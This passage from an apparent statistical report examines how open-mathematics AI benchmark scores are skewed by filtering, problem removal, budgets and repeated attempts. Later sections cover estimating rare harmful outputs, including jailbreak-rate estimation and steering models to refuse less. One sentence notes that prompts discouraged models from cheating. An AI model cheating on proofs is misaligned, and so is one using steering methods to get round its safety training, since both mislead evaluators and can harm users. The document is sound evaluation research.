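Filtering also puts the model used for filtering at a disadvantage. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each have a 50% chance on ten problems and no chance on the rest, and their ten problems don't overlap. If the designer removes the problems that A solves in one run, A will solve about 2.5 of the remaining problems in its next run and B will solve about five, so B will look twice as good. If the designer records A's score as zero without rerunning it, the gap will grow from about 2.5 problems to about five.

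Some pools of problems start with a score of 0% by definition. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind library that supplied most of the statements in FrontierMath Erdős. The library contains 1,642 conjectures marked as open. When maintainers learn of a solution, they move the conjecture to another category, so every new version of the open pool starts at 0%, however fast AI improves.

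To make longer comparisons possible, Firsching and colleagues also fixed a set of 100 open statements, which stay in the set after they are solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none of them in early runs on modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 as solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, and one follows from a newly settled conjecture. The other three already had solutions in the literature, so they should not have been included. The 17% combines the efforts of humans and AI systems and isn't comparable with the early scores of zero.

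Bloom's selection was also a filter of this kind, because it excluded problems that AI had already solved. Epoch AI reports his rough estimate that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of similar calibre by August 2026. Adding those back would give a pool of 71 to 73 problems, of which AI had solved between 4% and 7% before GPT-6 Astra was tested. Those solutions came from various systems with unknown numbers of attempts, so this isn't a solve rate for any model. Still, the other four models' scores of zero on FrontierMath Erdős don't mean that AI had never solved problems like these before.

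Selecting problems that a system has already solved causes the opposite distortion. After AlphaProof Nexus had resolved its nine Erdős statements, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried simpler versions of the system on the same nine. The simplest, a set of independent agents that write proofs and get error messages from Lean, also solved all nine, but at a higher cost on the hardest ones. This is good evidence that those nine didn't require the elaborate design. It doesn't show which design solves more problems overall, because the simpler versions never tried the 344 statements that the full system had missed and might have solved some of them.

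*OpenFrontiers* tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. Because these problems are all known to have solutions, agents should do better on them than on open problems generally. Even so, without access to the literature, each agent solved between zero and seven. Most of their successes were on the same three problems, which can be solved with short constructions.

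### Removing problems after the results are in

Epoch AI's verifier benchmark shows how much later edits can change a small count. Epoch has dropped two problems as too minor, one in March 2026 and Brian's hypergraph problem in July, and AI had produced solutions to both. Depending on which of the two edits we accept, the share of the March pool that AI had solved was:

| Pool | Solved by AI | Share |
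|---|---|---|
| Both problems kept | 2 of 16 | 12.5% |
| Only the first removed | 1 of 15 | 6.7% |
| Both removed | 0 of 14 | 0% |

Epoch has a reasonable case for both removals. The benchmark is meant to measure progress on problems that mathematicians care about, and a solution can show that a problem was less interesting than it seemed. Epoch had tried to avoid this by grading problems conservatively, explaining in its FAQ that it would be "disappointing to downgrade" a problem after somebody had solved it.

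But solved problems get much closer scrutiny than unsolved ones. According to Epoch AI's changelog, these are the only two problems it has removed for lack of notability. Any equally minor unsolved problems are still in the denominator. Removing minor problems only after AI solves them lowers the solve rate, and in the extreme case could keep it near zero indefinitely because the organisers decided that each solved problem must have been easy. It would be fairer to re-examine a random sample of unsolved problems by the same standard, ideally with reviewers who don't know which ones AI has solved.

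Adding problems also affects the score, because the percentage solved can fall while the number solved rises. Epoch expanded the benchmark to 50 problems on the same day it removed Brian's. One solution adds 6.7 percentage points in a pool of 15 problems, but only two in a pool of 50. Outsiders can correct for the change in size if they have a dated list of the problems and the results on each. Epoch publishes dated notes on its edits, but in June it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website, which makes the correction harder.

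### Problems that no system can solve

Other removals push the measured rate up, because the removed problems would add failures without giving a system a fair chance to succeed. Besides the two problems with unreliable verifiers, Epoch dropped one in September that asked for a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that any counterexample was small enough for the verifier to check.

Epoch's guess that between 10% and 40% of its problems have no solution of the required form has a similar effect on a larger scale. If a fraction u of a pool of N problems is unsolvable and a system solves s, its solve rate on the solvable problems is

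s/(N(1 − u)).

For two solved problems out of 50, this raises the rate from 4% to between 4.4% and 6.7%. The exact 95% interval for 2 out of 50 is much wider, from 0.5% to 13.7%, so a forecaster looking at a first success can mostly ignore the correction.

Unsolvable problems matter much more later, because the highest possible score is somewhere between 60% and 90%. A system that had solved 30 of the 50 problems might have solved two-thirds of the solvable ones or all of them. Unsolvable problems also make up a growing share of those left. If 15 of the 50 have no solution and AI solves 20 of the others, half of the remaining 30 are impossible, which would slow progress for a reason unrelated to AI.

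Pools of Lean statements mostly avoid this problem, because a model can prove that a conjecture is false. A few statements might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, but errors in the statements are a more common risk. Firsching and colleagues checked a different frozen set of 100 statements, mostly known results, and found 14 that didn't match what the mathematicians had meant. Four of the 14 were unprovable as written, which limits the score on that set to 96%, and three were weaker than intended.

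Errors can also make a problem trivial. One OEIS conjecture in Adamczewski's benchmark is that a sequence matches another sequence shown in a paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the statement was automatically true, and a Claude model "solved" it for $3. Adamczewski didn't check all 492 statements and expects some others are wrong too. A few trivial successes hardly affect a score of 147 out of 492, but one would be enough to create a false first success on a harder set of problems.

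### Related problems and the effective sample size

The formulas for confidence intervals assume that each problem is a separate test. AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős successes include two parts of problem 12, and the answer to part (ii) implies the answer to part (i). The system proved them separately, but its proof of part (i) adds little information about what it could do beyond its proof of part (ii).

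Most related problems have looser connections, such as a shared technique. Statisticians measure the connection by the correlation r between the results on two problems in the same group, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that a system always solves both or neither. Suppose a pool consists of groups, or clusters, of m problems each. If v is the variance of the result on one problem, the variance of the number solved in a cluster is

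mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv(1 + (m − 1)r).

The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is how much the correlation inflates the variance. A pool of n problems therefore gives as precise an average as a smaller number of unrelated problems, called the effective sample size:

n/(1 + (m − 1)r).

FrontierMath Erdős includes seven conjectures about Sidon sets. If the correlation between any two of them were 0.5, the seven would provide as much information as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 unrelated conjectures.

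The effect on the whole pool is larger than that suggests, because each Sidon conjecture still counts separately toward the benchmark's score. If the other 61 conjectures are unrelated, the variance of the total is (61 + 7 × 4)v = 89v, compared with 68v if all the conjectures were independent. The effective sample size is then 68²/89, or about 52. If the correlation were 0.1, it would be 64.

As with the three Hadwiger-Nelson conjectures, dependence matters less for a model that scores zero. Even if a model would always solve either all seven Sidon conjectures or none, the one-sided upper limit would rise only from 4.3% to 4.7%. The greater risk is overreacting to a jump in the score. If one new idea settled all seven, GPT-6 Astra's score would rise from 3% to 13%, and a forecaster who treated them as independent successes would greatly overestimate how many other conjectures the model could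 now solve.

Nobody has measured r for these benchmarks. Estimating it would take many successes across many groups, and a pool with two solved problems has too few. A forecaster can only try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion changes.

The comparison between OEIS and Erdős problems passes this test. The 492 OEIS conjectures concern only 444 sequences, and some contributors repeatedly ask the same kind of question. The four most expensive conjectures that Claude solved all came from Peter Bala and involve congruences modulo powers of a prime. If all the conjectures came in clusters of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the effective sample size would be about 176, and the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.8's 30% would grow from four percentage points to seven. The score would still be far above any that a model has achieved on FrontierMath Erdős in a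 standard run.

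## Repeated attempts and larger budgets

In the main run of FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra made one attempt at each conjecture and solved 3% of them. Over a longer and more expensive series of attempts, it solved 7% at least once. Neither figure is the chance that the model would solve a particular conjecture on another attempt.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p, the earlier formula for at least one success in a pool of problems applies to repeated attempts at one problem too:

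pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A system with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of solving the problem within ten. (This and the other calculations below are illustrations.)

Nobody knows p, so testers make n attempts and count the c that succeed. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average, because the formula flattens out as p rises: overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it lowers the result. The standard estimator avoids this by working out how often a random choice of k of the n recorded attempts would include a success. There are C(n, k) possible choices, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the estimate is

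1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

For example, GPT-6 Astra solved conjecture #1 in two of four attempts. Only one of the six possible pairs of attempts consists of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. The cruder method gives 75%.

Testers usually average pass@k over all the problems in a benchmark, and this average rises much more slowly with k than the formula for a single problem would predict. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system from 2025, solved 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, an older benchmark with known answers, with one attempt each and 49% with sixteen. If the system had had a 27% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved over 99% with sixteen. Going from one attempt to two added 6.9 percentage points, and going from eight to sixteen added 4.0.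 Most of the extra attempts went to problems the system could already solve or had little chance of ever solving.

A model with a low first-attempt score can therefore improve greatly with more attempts or not at all. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes tests of a small model on base-7 arithmetic. On three-digit addition, the model's success rate rose from 8% on the first attempt to 98% within 32 attempts. On multiplication with seven or more digits, it remained at zero after 32 attempts.

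Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. Lean checks this automatically on FrontierMath Erdős. When proofs are written in ordinary prose, someone still has to find the correct answer among, say, ten wrong ones.

### GPT-6 Astra's other attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom ran the same pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra many more times, with larger budgets and several agent configurations. The counts below include the main run.

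| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| #1 | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Fifty-six of the unsolved conjectures had between two and five completed attempts each, and the other seven fell outside that range. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the number of attempts ad hoc and left out those that infrastructure failures cut short, so they warn against reading the results as a benchmark score.

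The repeats show that the successes on #74 and #126 were not luck. The model succeeded in all six attempts at #74, so its chance of success per attempt is at least 61%, with 95% confidence. It is fairer to exclude the main-run success that drew attention to each conjecture. That leaves five out of five for #74 and three out of three for #126, with lower limits of 55% and 37%. The model also didn't depend on one particular trick. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of #74 and three among the four proofs of #126.

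The other three conjectures are less certain. Conjecture #1 concerns how tightly one can pack whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Erdős dated it to 1931 and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". The model's two disproofs are essentially the same. Under Conjecture #548, a graph with enough edges must contain every tree of a given size. The model's proof is "surprisingly short and elegant", but the model found it in only one of three attempts. The exact 95% confidence interval for a success rate based on one success in three attempts is 1% to 91%.

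The model failed all 172 attempts at the 56 conjectures it never solved, which puts its average chance of success per attempt below about 1.7%. This limit holds even if the conjectures differ greatly in difficulty, as long as the average is weighted by number of attempts. We know very little about any single conjecture, however. One that failed three times could still have a chance as high as 63%, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. But there can't be many conjectures with high chances. If four had a 20% chance each, all four would remain unsolved after three attempts each about 7% of the time, but with ten such conjectures this would happen only about 0.1% of the time.

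From the result of 2 of 68 alone, we couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra had a small chance on every conjecture or a large chance on a few. The repeated attempts are strong evidence that it had a large chance on a few. If Epoch repeated the main run on the same 68 conjectures, the model would very probably solve #74 and #126 again. The interval calculated earlier, 0.4% to 10.2%, estimates its success rate on other conjectures of this kind, and repeating the same ones does little to narrow it.

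### The solution that cost $405

The $405 disproof of #1 came in the main run but doesn't count towards the 3%, because the harness had under-recorded the model's costs. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom could correct this without running the model again because lowering a spending limit can only remove successes. An attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300, apart from any difference in how the model paced itself, so they only had to recalculate the cost of the three successes. If the harness had overestimated costs instead, it would have stopped attempts too early, and recalculating costs couldn't have shown whether those attempts would have succeeded with the rest of the money.

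A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on prices. If OpenAI had priced GPT-6 Astra like GPT-5.6 Sol, the same computation would have scored 4%. This dependence is reasonable for someone deciding what to buy, but it can mislead a forecaster estimating capability, because a price cut can raise the score with no change to the model.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000 and that of all attempts together at over $220,000. The first figure matches the intended limit of $300 per attempt, but at real prices the 65 attempts that failed outright and the three successes must have cost about $37,000. The model solved three conjectures in that run, at about $12,000 each. The other $183,000 or so added only two more, at about $90,000 each. Solving the same conjectures again cost less than $3,000 in total, and nearly all the rest went on failed attempts.

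### How solve rates grow with spending

These attempts were too irregular to show how the solve rate depends on the budget, and Epoch AI suggests testing this systematically. The best measurement so far comes from OEIS Open, the benchmark of 492 lesser-known conjectures. Adamczewski recorded how much each attempt had spent when it solved its conjecture, so he could use a run with a $200 limit to estimate the solve rate at any lower limit. Solve rates rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau by $200. The estimates are imperfect because the models knew their budgets and might have worked differently with smaller ones.

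At that rate, raising the limit from $50 to $200 should add about six points. This is consistent with Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores of 22% on the full set with $50 and 29% on the random subset with $200. But each further ten points costs ten times as much, so if the pattern continued, going from Claude Fable 5's 44% to 54% would take about $2,000 per conjecture.

Failures account for most of the cost even on this easier benchmark. The conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 solved cost an average of $10 each. If each of its 345 failures used the full $50 budget, the total cost was about $127 per solved conjecture.

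A larger budget can fund either more attempts or longer ones. *h1* (2026) compares the two on five open Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Single long attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures, while a policy of three attempts cost $202 to do at least as well. Every system in the comparison had solved all five problems at least once, so this is evidence about the cost of solving problems already known to be within reach. In a related test on six problems, one attempt with detailed prompts did better than six attempts with brief ones. Among other things, the detailed prompts discouraged the model from giving up or cheating.

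*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites work in which separate attempts did better than one longer attempt, partly because a model that keeps extending one attempt explores fewer ideas. A pass@k figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget for each attempt.

### A better model or a bigger budget

A first success on a benchmark may come from a larger budget rather than a better model. If Epoch had set the limit on FrontierMath Erdős at $100, only two of GPT-6 Astra's six successes on #74 would have counted, and none on #126. The model would have had about a two-in-three chance of scoring zero, as the other four models did. At $200, it would have had about an 83% chance of solving at least one problem. Both figures assume it would have worked at the same pace. Someone who ran it at $100 one month and $300 the next might well have reported a breakthrough.

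Every model had the same $300 limit in the corrected main run, so budget doesn't explain the difference between models there. It could partly explain why GPT-6 Astra solved five conjectures and the other models solved none. All the extra attempts used GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch spent over $220,000 on it, compared with at most about $20,000 on each of the other models.

The most direct test is to give the old model the new model's budget. *CurveShift* (2026) reports a comparison close to this. On hard problems, older models succeeded in 3.8% of attempts and solved 7.0% within ten attempts, while newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt. If the older models' chance of success had been 3.8% on every problem, they would have solved 32% within ten attempts, more than the newer models solved in one. They solved far fewer because they kept failing on the same problems. The newer models' lead is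 thus very unlikely to come from luck or a modest number of extra attempts. But the comparison measures budgets in attempts rather than dollars, and newer models use more computing power per attempt. It also doesn't show what the older models could have done with much longer attempts.

According to First Proof (2026), GPT-6 Astra on its own produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems in the third batch, in October 2026, for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, produced nine for $1,888, or 52 times as much. In the previous batch, OpenAI's model had produced five for $117 and ProofCouncil seven for $3,200. Both scores rose while spending fell, so larger budgets can't explain the improvement, though the batches contained different problems. A forecaster who compared OpenAI's model in the second batch with ProofCouncil in the third would see a rise from five to nine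 and might credit all of it to a better model. Half of that rise is the difference between running GPT-6 Astra alone and running it inside ProofCouncil. High spending doesn't guarantee a high score either, since a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and produced no passing answers.

To compare systems at equal cost, testers can log the spending at each success, as Adamczewski did, and compare the full curves of successes against spending. Comparing at a single spending limit can mislead if one model is better at quick solutions and another at long ones. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) instead measures coverage@cost, the number of distinct problems solved for a given total spend. Suppose a system works on each problem until it solves it, then moves on to the next. If the average number of attempts needed is finite, the number of problems solved grows in proportion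 to spending. If the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls like k^(−α), with α below 1, the number solved grows like spending to the power α. With α = 0.5, ten times the money solves only about three times as many problems.

Later solutions to the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures suggest that a better model can succeed where more spending had mostly failed. Epoch AI's results page listed 17 of the conjectures as solved by 29 October. People or other AI systems had solved at least 12 of these that GPT-6 Astra had not. Many of the solutions came from the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October release. This isn't a comparison at equal cost, because OpenAI's figure for average computing power leaves out failed attempts.

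### Bayesian estimates from a few runs

Estimates of pass@k are unreliable when k is close to the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved #548 once in three attempts, so the standard estimate of pass@3 is 100%. If that attempt had also failed, the estimate would have been 0%.

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend estimating each model's underlying chance of success instead. In the simplest version, the analyst starts with a uniform prior for every problem. After cᵢ successes in n attempts at problem i, Laplace's rule gives the estimate μᵢ = (cᵢ + 1)/(n + 2). The benchmark score is the average of μᵢ over all M problems, and its variance is

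(1/M²) × Σ μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)/(n + 3).

Unlike pass@k, this method has a simple formula for the uncertainty, so a tester can see when two models are too close to rank and run more attempts only where needed. In one simulation, it took about 199 attempts at each of 30 problems to rank two models with true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% with 95% confidence.

Hariri and colleagues also ranked 11 real models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On one set, their ranking settled after an average of 27 attempts per problem, while the best version of pass@k needed about 49. With a uniform prior, their method always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. This somewhat favours their method in the comparison, because the reference ranking was also based on average success, measured over 80 attempts. Someone who needs only one correct proof may still care more about pass@k.

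When scores are near zero, the uniform prior makes the estimated solve rate far too high. After three failures at a conjecture, it gives an estimate of 1/5, or 20%. Applied to the 56 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra never solved, that estimate would imply about 11 solutions in the next round of attempts, after 172 attempts had produced none. The ranking of models might be unaffected.

A better prior for each conjecture is based on the results for all of them. The beta distribution with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, which the previous section used as an example of a very uneven pool, fits GPT-6 Astra's results quite well. Under this prior, three attempts at each of the 61 conjectures in the table above would be expected to solve about five, and the model solved five.

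| Record | Observed rate | Uniform prior | Uneven prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 (#74) | 100% | 88% | 86% |
| 4 of 4 (#126) | 100% | 83% | 81% |
| 2 of 4 (#1) | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 1 of 3 (#548, #571) | 33% | 40% | 26% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% | 1.3% |

The two priors give nearly the same estimates for #74 and #126, but their estimates differ by a factor of 16 for a conjecture that three attempts have failed to solve. For one more attempt at each of the 61, the uniform prior predicts about 14 solutions and the uneven prior about three. The second figure is much more believable, though it combines attempts with different budgets. It also looks somewhat better than it is because the prior was chosen using the same results. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* describes earlier work that uses beta distributions in a similar way to predict pass@k for larger k.

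Hariri and colleagues suggest that the prior could also come from an older version of the same model. In their simulations, a few attempts by the older version helped rank the new versions sooner, but sixteen attempts eventually made the ranking worse because the old results outweighed the new ones. If every older model scored zero on a benchmark, such a prior would pull the new model's estimate towards zero too. Using it means assuming that the new model is much like the old one, and a first success is a reason to doubt that.

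## Estimating the chance of success on tasks no model has solved

Running a system more times is the obvious way to learn about a task it has never solved, but it soon becomes too expensive. If the chance of success is 1 in 10,000 per attempt, a system needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, by the arithmetic behind the rule of three. At $300 per attempt, the limit on FrontierMath Erdős, that would cost about $9 million for one conjecture. (This and the other worked examples below are illustrations.)

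Safety testers have the same problem, because a score of zero doesn't show that a model will never answer harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

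An AI judge labelled these answers. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, most requests would get at least one false hit. Such errors probably don't explain the result for Llama, because the same judge would then have flagged most of Olmo's requests too. Rare failures matter because so many people use these models. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer means about one a day.

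### Multiplying the chances of each stage

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate a small chance of success without waiting for one. Their milestone method splits a task into stages that an agent must complete in order. The tester measures how often the agent completes each stage when it starts with the earlier ones already done. For three stages, the estimate is

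P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂),

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of completing stage two after completing stage one.

Suppose an agent has to find a bug in a program, fix it, and use the program's output to answer a question. If its chances at the three stages are 5%, 5% and 4%, each given success at the earlier stages, its chance of completing the whole task is 1 in 10,000. With 100 tries at each stage, a tester would expect about five, five and four successes, and the resulting estimate for the whole task would have a standard deviation of about 90% of the true value. That estimate is rough, but a tester who only ran the whole task would need about 13,000 attempts to get one as precise.

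The estimate is too low if the agent can succeed in another way. Suppose it can also guess the final answer without fixing the program, and this works once in 1,000 attempts. The true chance is then about 0.11%, eleven times the estimate.

The estimate can also be wrong if later stages depend on how the agent completed the earlier ones. Some testers start each stage from a human-written solution. If the agent completes stage three 4% of the time from a clean human solution but only 1% of the time from its own messy one, the estimate is four times too high. Starting from the agent's own successes avoids this, but there may be very few of them. Suppose one in five of its successes at stage one gives it a 25% chance at stage two, and the others give it no chance. Its average chance at stage two is 5%. But if the tester runs 100 tries at stage two from only five successes, there is a 33% chance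 that none of the five is a good one, and then all 100 tries will fail.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Their ten tasks included logic puzzles, debugging and spreadsheet calculations, and each had two to eight milestones. They used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, and ran each whole task 100 times and each stage 100 times, starting the stages from the agent's own earlier successes.

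The estimates were good when a full run counted as successful only if the agent had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The measured rate then fell outside the confidence interval for just one of the ten tasks. It fell outside for seven when any run with a correct final answer counted as successful. The table shows five of the tasks and includes estimates from an expert-assisted method described below.

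| Task | Success rate (final answer only) | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 67% (75%) | 14% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 79% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |

Counting seven misses slightly overstates the problem, because each success rate comes from only 100 runs and three of the misses, including the one on the Collatz task, are small enough to be chance. But all ten milestone estimates were below the measured rates, so the estimates are biased downward. The tasks were also chosen to suit the method, since each stage depended on the result of the previous one.

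The most worrying result for forecasting first successes is from the task of modifying a program twice. The estimate was 30 times too low on this task, the only one with a success rate below 25%. One task can't show that the method generally fails when success is rare, but the method is meant for such tasks, and this test provides no evidence that it works on them.

GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo are outdated, but testing a newer model wouldn't remove the bias, because it comes from ignoring other routes to the answer. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to get worse as tasks become more complex and have more possible solutions.

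The approach is much safer when there is only one route and the tester knows the right answer at every step. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the prompt fixed the strategy, so the researchers could test a model on a random sample of steps with correct inputs, then predict the success rate and cost of the full run before paying for it. Over so many steps, a small error in the estimated failure rate per step can still change the prediction a great deal. Without error correction, a system that fails one step in a million has a 37% chance of completing a million steps, and one that fails one step in ten million has a 90% chance.

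### Counting an expert's help

For tasks where an agent gets stuck at a milestone, Phuong and colleagues proposed the expert best-of-N method. At each step the agent produces N possible actions, and the tester ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking number i on the list counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Converted back to a probability, the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is the product, over all steps, of

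1/(i(i + 1)).

Picking the top suggestion multiplies the estimate by 1/2, the next one by 1/6 and the one after that by 1/12. These factors add up to 1 over an endless list, so they form a valid probability distribution, but they have little to do with how often the agent makes progress. If all 16 suggestions are good, the factor should be 1, but the formula gives 1/2. The formula can also give a factor that is too high. If only one of the 16 works and it happens to be at the top, the factor should be around 1/16, but the formula still gives 1/2.

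In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the underestimates were severe. The estimates were below the true rate on all ten tasks and barely correlated with it. For repeated doubling, which the agent completed 96% of the time, the estimate was 0.4%. That is (1/2)⁸, the result of picking the top suggestion at each of eight steps. The estimates were this low even though Højmark and colleagues averaged only the successful runs, which should have raised the estimates.

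They also argue that no formula can turn bits of help into a reliable probability of success. Adding a trivial step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, adds at least one bit but barely changes the chance of success. With enough trivial steps, the easy task will need as many bits as a hard one, and a formula would give both the same probability even though their chances of success differ.

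### Making the rare event more common

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods from engineers, who have long had to estimate the chance of rare structural failures. One such method, subset simulation, resembles the milestone method but explores many ways of reaching each stage. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts it to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and derives the intermediate stages from data instead of having a person define them.

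Another method is importance sampling. The tester modifies the model to make success more common, then corrects for the change. Each successful output y counts as p(y)/q(y) of a success, where p(y) is its probability under the original model and q(y) is its probability under the modified one. Suppose the modified model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and each successful output was 1,000 times more likely under the modified model than under the original. Those 100 attempts give an estimate of (10 × 0.001)/100, or 1 in 10,000, for the original model's chance of success.

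Angell and colleagues used this method to estimate the chance of harmful answers. They modified a model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrained part of the model to estimate the chance of much rarer events. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as a particular word appearing in a short text, 128 samples from the small model GPT-2 usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

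That figure leaves out the compute used to train the modified model, which took 38,400 samples for each single-word event. For one event with a chance of about 1 in 10,000, ordinary sampling needed 29,000 samples and the new method needed only 256 after training. With training included, the new method used more than twice as much compute as ordinary sampling. It saved compute only for rarer events, and used 1/35 as much for one with a chance of about 1 in 800,000.

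Importance sampling is promising for safety tests because testers know roughly what harmful answers look like and can push a model towards them. It is much less promising for open problems, because nobody knows how to push a model towards a proof that nobody has found. Anyone who did know how would use the modified model to find the proof.

### Extrapolating to more attempts

If a system has solved some problems in a pool, its results on those may help predict how many others it would solve with many more attempts. The standard estimator of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, can't make this prediction because it needs at least k attempts at each problem. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for predicting pass@k from fewer attempts.

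The most common method is to plot pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. This often predicts success rates above 100%. The points on the line aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts. The relationship at small k also may not continue at large k.

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a beta distribution to the chances of success across the pool. If a system solves problem i in cᵢ of nᵢ attempts, the probability of that result is

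C(nᵢ, cᵢ) × B(a + cᵢ, b + nᵢ − cᵢ)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function. They choose the a and b that make the results for all the problems together most likely. The predicted average pass@k is then

1 − B(a, b + k)/B(a, b).

They tested this on coding contests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, using existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. They used at most 10,000 attempts in total, or about 100 per problem, to predict the results of up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Their predictions were the closest to the measured rates, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. An earlier way of fitting a beta distribution, which grouped the problems into bins, consistently underestimated the rates.

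Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers divided their attempts among problems. They made each new attempt on a problem with the fewest successes so far, because problems that a system solves easily reveal little about pass@k when k is large. Their formula for the ideal allocation implies that, to predict pass@1,000, testers should make the most attempts on problems with about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success per attempt.

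For problems that no system has solved, the prediction depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. The previous section gave repeated results for 61 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures, five of which GPT-6 Astra solved at least once. The uneven beta distribution used there, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95, fits those results fairly well and predicts that the model would solve about 19 of the 61 within 1,000 attempts at each. But the results fit equally well if the other 56 conjectures are impossible for the model, in which case it would still have solved only five after 1,000 attempts at each. Most of the conjectures were attempted only two to five times, which is too few to distinguish between these forecasts.

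Kazdan and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation in which half the problems had a 30% chance of success and the other half were impossible. When they spread attempts evenly, their method overestimated pass@1,000 because it couldn't tell impossible problems from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the unsolved problems fixed this, but they note that it helps little when nearly all the problems are hard, as on the benchmarks discussed here. If a system has solved nothing, the best fit sets *a* to zero and predicts that the system will never solve any of the problems.

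### Forecasting the most extreme cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask a related question about safety in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If a developer tests a few hundred queries and none reliably produces a harmful answer, how bad will the worst of 100,000 similar queries be?

They start by measuring the chance p that each query produces the behaviour, even when it is tiny. Then they convert it to a score,

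ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, says that for many distributions the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a simple rule at the top end:

ln S = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The worst query in n has S of about 1/n, so its score should be

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it, which assumes that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000, the factor is 2/3. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

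They tested the method on 100,000 computer-generated queries for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which they call the log-normal method. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

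| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given chance | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

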